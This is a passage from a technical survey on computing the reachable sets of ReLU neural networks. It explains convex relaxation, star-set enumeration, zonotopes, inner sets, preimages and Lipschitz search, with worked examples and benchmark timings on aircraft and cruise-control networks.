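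*UR4NNV* (2024) computes a set inside the reachable set to distinguish real violations from false alarms. If part of that set lies outside Y, the violation is real.

### Relaxed solutions that no input produces

An LP solver returns values for all the variables along with its bound, and these values can look like a counterexample. For the acceleration and braking commands, the forbidden-polytope test maximises t subject to y₁ − 0.3 ≥ t and y₂ − 0.3 ≥ t. The optimum is t = 0.2, with y₁ = y₂ = ½ and x = 0. This solution appears to show that the controller accelerates and brakes at the same time on input 0. The network actually outputs (0, 0) on this input, so the solution is *spurious*.

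*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a verifier design that distinguishes relaxed solutions from real ones. Its propagation stage uses only a linear relaxation. This stage can close a case, with multipliers that prove that the constraints contradict each other, or leave it open, but it can't report a counterexample. Another stage does that by enforcing the exact ReLU equations on selected neurons and validating any counterexample it finds.

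The bounds have the same limitation. Mao and colleagues assume that the solver finds the best bounds its constraints allow, but this does not establish whether any real output attains them. The solver reports both bounds for the maximum network in the same way, although the network attains the lower bound of 0 and never reaches the upper bound of 1.5.

Running the network on the input that the solver returns can confirm a violation, but if it doesn't, the relaxed output may still occur at a different input. In the two-segment example, the relaxation allows the output (½, 0) together with any x from 0 to ½. If the solver returns x = 0.2, the network outputs (0.2, 0), which doesn't match, but the network does output (½, 0) at x = ½. Ruling out an output would therefore require a proof that covers the whole region, because a mismatch rules out only one input.

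### The exception for a single output

With one output, these difficulties mostly disappear. If a network is continuous and its input region is connected, meaning that a path inside the region joins any two of its points, then its outputs form an interval. This is because, along a path between two inputs, a continuous output takes every value between those at the two ends. An interval is convex, so the reachable set is its own convex hull. If the region is also closed and bounded, the exact minimum and maximum are enough to determine which outputs occur.

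Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, base their definition of reachability on this fact. They take a single number computed from the network's outputs, such as the confidence in one label, and find its lower and upper bounds. They require this number to be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast it can change, and conclude that every value between the bounds occurs for some input. Their definition allows a small error in the bounds, so values very close to them may not occur.

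Two inputs can therefore be enough to prove that infinitely many outputs occur. The maximum network gives 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0), so every value between 0 and 1 occurs somewhere on the line between these inputs. The maker of the braking controller needs one input that gives zero force, another that gives full force, and a proof that the force never leaves this range.

The bounds must be exact to settle every output. For the maximum network, the two inputs show that every output from 0 to 1 occurs, and the triangle relaxation shows that no output below 0 or above 1.5 does. The values between 1 and 1.5 remain undecided until a tighter method lowers the upper bound to 1. Unlike in the two-segment example, each improvement in the bound settles more of the question.

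A similar argument applies when the inputs are unlimited. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer and one output, the biases can be dropped when deciding whether every real number occurs as an output. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The network therefore outputs every real number exactly when its output is positive at some input and negative at another. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so it outputs every real number, while ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which is never negative.

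Finding an input with a non-zero output takes only polynomial time. If that output is negative, the remaining question is whether the output is ever positive, that is, whether the interval property "the output never exceeds 0" fails. So for a network with one output, even a question about all possible outputs can become a question about a bound, although that bound may still be hard to compute.

The exception requires a connected input region and a continuous network. If the region consists of two separate boxes, as in one of the aircraft properties, the outputs may form two intervals with a gap between them. A network whose output neuron is a step function is not continuous, and it can output 0 and 1 without outputting ½. The exception also applies only to each output separately. In the two-segment example, both outputs have the exact range 0 to 1, but these ranges don't determine which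 pairs occur.

The largest value of an output is the smallest number b for which the interval property "the output never exceeds b" holds. A complete verifier can approximate this value as closely as required by testing different values of b. Finding it is therefore an interval question, although Huang and colleagues list it under reachability.

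## Computing reachable sets by other means

The best way to compute a reachable set depends mostly on how many inputs can vary. With about five varying inputs and a few hundred ReLUs, a tool can compute the set exactly by listing its linear pieces. For larger problems, it can usually prove only half of the claim that the reachable set equals Y, using either an outer set to show that no output falls outside Y or an inner set to show that every point in Y is reachable. Most of these methods still use convex relaxation.

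### Exact enumeration with star sets

The reachable set of a ReLU network is a union of polytopes, so an exact method can compute it by passing the input region through the network one neuron at a time and splitting it where a ReLU's input is zero. Early versions stored each polytope as a list of inequalities. This makes linear layers slow, because multiplying such a polytope by a weight matrix usually requires converting between its faces and its vertices.

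Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the conversion by storing each polytope as a *star set*. A star set has a centre c, some vectors v₁, …, vₘ and linear inequalities on the coefficients α:

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d }

At the start, the coefficients can be the input coordinates themselves. A linear layer replaces c with Wc + b and each v with Wv, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. The method splits the star into two copies only when a ReLU is unstable. It adds the inequality "pre-activation at least 0" to one copy and "pre-activation at most 0" to the other, where it also sets that neuron's coordinate to zero.

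The two-segment network, y = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) with x between −1 and 1, needs only one split:

1. The linear layer gives the star (α, −α) with α between −1 and 1.
2. The first ReLU splits it at α = 0. The copy with α ≥ 0 stays (α, −α), and the copy with α ≤ 0 becomes (0, −α).
3. The second ReLU is stable in both copies. It turns the first into (α, 0), with α from 0 to 1, and leaves the second as (0, −α), with α from −1 to 0.

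These two stars are exactly the two segments. Neither contains (½, ½), so that output never occurs. The first star contains (0.3, 0) at α = 0.3, and since α is still the input, an input of 0.3 produces this output.

Exact stars are therefore enough to check both halves of the equality. Proving that no output falls outside a convex Y takes one LP for each combination of a star and a face of Y. Proving that every point in Y is reached can be much harder, because the stars have to cover Y jointly. With one output, each star is an interval, and sorting the intervals shows any gap. With several outputs, a program can subtract the stars from Y one at a time and check whether anything is left, but each subtraction can split the remainder into several polytopes.

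### How the number of pieces grows

The worst case is still 2ᴺ pieces for N unstable neurons, but the number is usually much smaller. *SyReNN* (2021) cites a result by Hanin and Rolnick that the expected number of linear pieces in a randomly initialised network grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

Measurements on trained networks are available for the aircraft networks, which have five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports results for all 45 of them. Its appendix lists a count for each network, apparently the number of stars, which ranges from 88 to 70,631 for property 3. The tool nnenum, described in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020), uses the same splitting method with several improvements. The table compares the two tools on six networks where property 3 holds. The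 last column is for NNV's approximate method, which keeps a single star and encloses each unstable ReLU in its triangle.

| Network | Stars | NNV, exact | nnenum, exact | NNV, one approximate star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7 | 88 | 1.8 s | 0.8 s | proved in 0.3 s |
| 4-5 | 351 | 2.3 s | 1 s | proved in 0.8 s |
| 1-4 | 4,275 | 12.3 s | 2 s | proved in 1.0 s |
| 1-3 | 12,274 | 45.6 s | 4 s | undecided after 2.2 s |
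| 1-2 | 39,529 | 205.9 s | 9 s | undecided after 1.9 s |
| 1-1 | 70,631 | 398.5 s | 12 s | undecided after 1.9 s |

Although the timings come from different machines, they show that the exact method's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of stars. The approximate method takes about as long on the hard networks as on the easier ones, but it fails on the hard ones. Over all 45 networks, it proved 29 of the 42 true cases of property 3 in 52 seconds, while the exact method settled every case in 1,371 seconds.

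The stars don't depend on each other, so the work also divides well among processors. On one problem with 484,555 pieces, nnenum took 655 seconds with a single thread and about 15 seconds on a 48-core server.

The size of the input region matters as much as the network. Property 7 covers the whole input space of its network, and nnenum explored hundreds of millions of pieces before it found a violation. Images are harder still. Tran and colleagues tested a digit classifier with only 140 neurons but 784 inputs. The exact method proved one image robust up to a change of 0.0058 per pixel, then ran out of memory at larger changes. On classifiers with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it reached the one-hour time limit. Bak and colleagues made nnenum work on image networks with thousands of neurons when the pixel changes were small enough, but they consider enumeration "the wrong approach" for such networks.

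nnenum follows one path through the network to its end before starting the next, so it can check each star and then discard it. A user who needs the whole reachable set, however, has to keep every star. "Exact" here means exact in real arithmetic, but nnenum's LP solver rounds, and the tool doesn't correct for the rounding.

### Unions of convex outer sets

Another way to approximate a non-convex shape, which takes less computation, is to divide the input region into parts, compute a convex outer set for each part and take the union. The union contains the reachable set and need not be convex. Liu and colleagues illustrate how dividing the input region reduces the excess.

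The two-segment network's inputs can be divided into five intervals of width 0.4. Both neurons are stable on four of them, so the relaxation gives exact segments there. The middle interval, from −0.2 to 0.2, gives a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). This reduces the area of false outputs from 0.5 to 0.02. The union of the segments and the triangle proves that (½, ½) never occurs. It also proves the earlier requirement that the controller never accelerates and brakes at a strength of 0.3 or more at the same time.

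The union is still an outer set, so it proves that no output lies outside it, but not that every point inside it is an output. It does limit how far those points can be from real outputs. Every part of the input region contains at least one input, so every part's outer set contains at least one real output. If no outer set is more than 0.4 across, as here, every point in the union is within 0.4 of a real output. Smaller parts reduce this distance.

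As in branch-and-bound, splitting inputs is practical only when there are few of them, but it can then be faster than exact enumeration. ReluVal, which splits the inputs and bounds each part with a form of interval arithmetic, settled property 3 on all 45 aircraft networks in 416 seconds, less than a third of the time NNV's exact method needed. On property 9, however, nnenum had to enumerate 338,600 pieces and was still much faster than both a successor of ReluVal and ERAN, which first divides the region into 6,300 parts.

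### Sets that are not convex

A single set can also be non-convex if its description allows more than linear inequalities. The starting point is the *zonotope*, the set of points c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ where each factor β varies independently from −1 to 1. Zonotopes are convex and symmetric, and computing with them is very fast, but the bounds they give can be very loose. NNV's zonotope method took 3 seconds to check property 3 on all 45 aircraft networks but proved it on only two.

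A *polynomial zonotope* also allows products and powers of the factors, so its edges can curve inwards. Consider the two-segment network again. For x between −1 and 1, |x| exceeds x² by at most ¼, and ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|. This gives

y₁ = ½x + ½x² + e₁  
y₂ = −½x + ½x² + e₂

with both errors between 0 and ⅛. If x is positive or zero, then −½x + ½x² is at most 0, so y₂ is at most ⅛. If x is negative, the same holds for y₁. The two outputs can therefore never both exceed ⅛, which proves the braking requirement without any splitting. No convex outer set can do this.

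However, this set gives a looser limit on each output separately. At x = 1, it allows y₁ to reach 1.125, while the triangle relaxation gives the exact maximum of 1. A polynomial zonotope is therefore useful when the safe set is not convex, but it can be worse than the triangle relaxation for an ordinary interval property. Like any outer set, it can't be used to prove that the network produces a particular output.

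*Hybrid zonotopes* add factors that can take only two values, along with linear equations that connect the factors. They can represent a ReLU network's reachable set exactly. With a switch s that is either 0 or 1, the two segments are

0 ≤ y₁ ≤ s and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1 − s.

Setting s = 1 gives the first segment and s = 0 gives the second. Each unstable neuron adds one switch, so the description grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while a list of stars can double at each unstable neuron. But testing whether the set contains a given output is still hard, because it requires searching over the switches, which is a mixed-integer problem. Chung and Kousik's training method uses this representation.

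### Inner sets

An *inner set* contains only outputs that occur. Even for a network with several outputs, one can use continuity to prove that every point in a region of the output space occurs.

Suppose a network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two outputs, and each output always stays within 0.2 of the corresponding input. Then f(x) = x + e(x), where both entries of e(x) lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Every output in the square from −0.8 to 0.8 must occur:

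1. Pick any y in that square, and consider the map that sends x to y − e(x).
2. This map is continuous, and its values stay between −1 and 1, so it maps the input square into itself.
3. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map leaves some point x where it is. For that point, x = y − e(x), which means f(x) = y.

The argument requires proving only one thing about the network, the bound on e(x) = f(x) − x. This bound is an interval property of the network with an added connection carrying x to the output, so convex relaxation can prove it. Together with continuity, an outer set for the difference between outputs and inputs can show that particular points are outputs, which an outer set for the outputs alone cannot. If the outputs roughly follow Ax for an invertible matrix A, the same argument works after multiplying them by the inverse of A.

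Bounds on slopes work in a similar way. Suppose a network f has one input between −1 and 1 and one output, and its slope is always between 0.5 and 2. Then its outputs include every value within 0.5 of f(0) and no value more than 2 away from f(0), so the slope bounds give both an inner and an outer set. Goubault and Putot compute inner and outer sets from bounds on derivatives, for networks with smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

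If an inner set contains Y, every output in Y is reachable. An inner set doesn't show whether outputs outside it are reachable, so proving that the reachable set equals Y also requires an outer set contained in Y. The fixed-point argument fails for the two-segment network because no square fits inside two segments. It also fails whenever a ReLU network has more outputs than inputs. An exact list of stars still works in these cases if it is short enough.

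### Inputs that lead to a given output

We can also work backward from a set of outputs to find all the inputs that produce them. These inputs form the set's *preimage*, which is empty exactly when the network never produces an output in the set.

Exact stars give the exact preimage of any polytope. Each star still has the input coordinates as its coefficients, so adding the polytope's inequalities to the star leaves exactly the inputs that the network maps into the polytope. Tran and colleagues did this for a modified version of property 3 that one aircraft network violates. Of the network's 421 stars, 60 reached the unsafe outputs, and computing the complete set of violating inputs from the stars took about one second. Unlike a single counterexample, the complete set shows a designer how large the violating region is and where it lies.

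When there are too many stars, linear bounds can approximate the preimage from outside and inside. For the maximum network with inputs between 0 and 1, the inputs that give an output of at least 0.9 form an L-shaped strip with an area of 0.19. The triangle relaxation gives f ≤ ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½, so this preimage lies within the region x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.8, which has an area of 0.68. The lower bound f ≥ ½x₁ + ½x₂ guarantees an output of at least 0.9 whenever x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8, so the preimage contains that region, which has an area of 0.02.

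Using several lower lines helps. Slope 1 gives f ≥ x₁ and slope 0 gives f ≥ x₂, and the inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.9 or x₂ ≥ 0.9 make up the exact preimage, even though each line came from a convex relaxation. A nonempty inner bound proves that some output in the target set occurs, and an empty outer bound proves that none does. Neither proves that every output in the set occurs, because that would take a separate input for each output.

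### Closing in on one output's range

If a network has a single continuous output and the input region is connected, the reachable set is the interval between the output's exact minimum and maximum. Ruan and colleagues find these two values with a search that needs only the ability to run the network and a Lipschitz constant K for the output, not the network's weights.

If the output is w(a) at one input and w(b) at another, it can't fall faster than K from either end. Between a and b, it is therefore at least

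(w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2.

The method samples the point where this lower limit is smallest, which splits the interval in two and raises the limit. The lowest value sampled so far is an upper limit on the minimum. The search stops when the two limits are within a chosen tolerance of each other.

Along the line x₂ = 1 − x₁, the maximum network outputs the larger of x₁ and 1 − x₁. Its true minimum is ½, and K = 2 is a valid constant. Sampling both ends gives 1 twice, so the minimum lies between 0 and 1. Sampling the middle gives ½, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and ½. Sampling at 0.375 and 0.625 then narrows it to between 0.4375 and ½.

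For several inputs, the method nests the searches, minimising over the second input for each value of the first, and so on. Its running time depends on how many inputs vary and on K. Adding neurons affects this time only by changing K and the time for one run. On a two-input network with 250 neurons in six layers, the method took 15 seconds. SHERLOCK, which combines local search with a mixed-integer solver, took nearly ten minutes on a more powerful machine.

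Ruan and colleagues also varied eight pixels of small digit images, on networks with up to 19 layers. In one case, the confidence in the label "0" ranged from 74.36 to 99.98 per cent, so no other label could exceed 25.64 per cent and the network always classified the image as "0". Varying whole images this way is impractical. With 20 samples per search, a plain nested search would need 400 runs of the network for two inputs and 25.6 billion for eight. Their adaptive version reduces the number of runs by working on the most promising searches first.

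The guarantee depends on K. A value that is too large only slows the search, but one that is too small can make the result wrong. The practical version estimates K from the steepest slope between samples, multiplied by a factor above 1. In the example above, the first two samples are both 1, so the estimate is 0, and a search using it would stop and report a minimum of 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate becomes large enough as the samples fill the region, but a search stops after a finite number of samples. A user who needs a proof should compute K from the weights instead.

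If K is a valid Lipschitz constant, the method checks both directions of the equality to within the tolerance, because the Lipschitz bounds rule out values much beyond the sampled extremes.

### Networks inside a control loop

At each time step, a controller network takes the state of a system, such as a car's speed and distance, as input and outputs a command that changes the state. To find every state the system can enter, a tool computes an outer set for the first step and uses it as the input region for the second. The tool therefore carries any unreachable states in one step's set into the next step as if they were reachable.

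Keeping separate ranges for the state and the control input can make a bound far too loose, even when the network itself causes no error. Suppose the state s starts between −1 and 1, the controller gives u = −½s, and the next state is s + u. The state halves at every step, so after ten steps it is within 0.001 of zero. A tool that keeps only separate ranges for s and u adds [−1, 1] and [−½, ½] and gets [−1.5, 1.5], because the ranges don't record that u is negative whenever s is positive. After ten steps, its range is about [−58, 58].

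Star sets keep the connection between the state and the command because the same coefficients describe both. With s = α and u = −½α, the sum s + u is exactly ½α. *NNV* gives this as the reason stars avoid the blow-up seen with ordinary polyhedra.

Relaxation errors also accumulate, at a rate that depends on the system. Suppose each step adds 0.01 to each side of the range. The total excess on each side never exceeds 0.02 if the system halves deviations at each step, but reaches about 455 after 50 steps if the system increases them by 20 per cent at each step. A loose relaxation is therefore much less of a problem in a stable loop than in an unstable one.

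Exact enumeration removes the relaxation error, but every star from one step can split again in the next, so the number of stars grows quickly. NNV's approximate method instead encloses all the stars in one box after each step. This keeps the computation small but fills in any non-convex shape. For the two segments, the box is the whole unit square, which includes full acceleration and full braking at the same time.

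Tran and colleagues tested the approximate method on an adaptive cruise control system. A network with five layers of 20 neurons adjusts a car's control input every 0.1 seconds, and the car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. With a linear model of the cars, the method proved safety in about 10 seconds whenever the front car started at 27 metres per second or more, and it found violations at lower speeds. The result also depended on the model of the cars. When a small friction term made the model nonlinear, all six cases were unsafe, including the three that had been proved safe with the linear model. This analysis took about five minutes per case.

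ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, compares tools on such problems. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues) notes speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, and 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach takes a convex approach, bounding the controller with linear bound propagation, while CORA can use polynomial zonotopes, a non-convex approach.

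### Choosing a method

Convex relaxation is worth trying first even when the reachable set is not convex, because many questions can be answered without computing the exact set. Property 1 requires an aircraft network's score to be at most 1500, but on network 1-1 the score never reaches 1. Neurify, which combines relaxation with splitting, proved the property in 0.1 seconds, while nnenum took 10 seconds to go through every piece.

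Relaxation also speeds up exact enumeration. nnenum keeps a zonotope with each star to test whether a neuron is stable, and solves an LP only if that test is inconclusive. On property 3 for network 1-1, this reduced the single-thread time from 116 to 80 seconds. On property 1 for the same network, shrinking the zonotope after each split reduced the time from 129 to 50 seconds. The final list of stars is still exact because the zonotope is used only to skip unnecessary LPs.

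In the table, "nothing outside" and "everything inside" are the two halves of the equality. The sizes come from the examples in this and earlier sections, so they are rough guides.

| Question | Method | What it proves | Practical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all outputs lie in a convex set? | convex relaxation, with case splitting if needed | nothing outside | millions of parameters for small input regions |
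| Do all outputs lie in a non-convex set? | input splitting or polynomial zonotopes | nothing outside | about ten inputs or fewer for splitting |
| Exactly which outputs occur? | star sets | both halves, apart from rounding | about 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs |
| Exactly which outputs occur, in a compact form? | hybrid zonotopes | both halves, after a mixed-integer search | up to 240 neurons in training |
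| What is the exact range of one output? | Lipschitz-based search | both halves, up to a tolerance, if K is valid | up to 8 varying inputs, networks of 19 layers |
| Does every output in a box occur? | inner sets | everything inside | no more outputs than inputs, and tight bounds on the error or slopes |
| Which inputs lead to given outputs? | star sets, or linear bounds from both sides | whether any of those outputs occur | as for star sets, or larger with linear bounds |
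| Can a control loop enter a bad state? | outer sets, one step at a time | nothing outside | 100 neurons and 50 steps in 10 seconds to 6 minutes |
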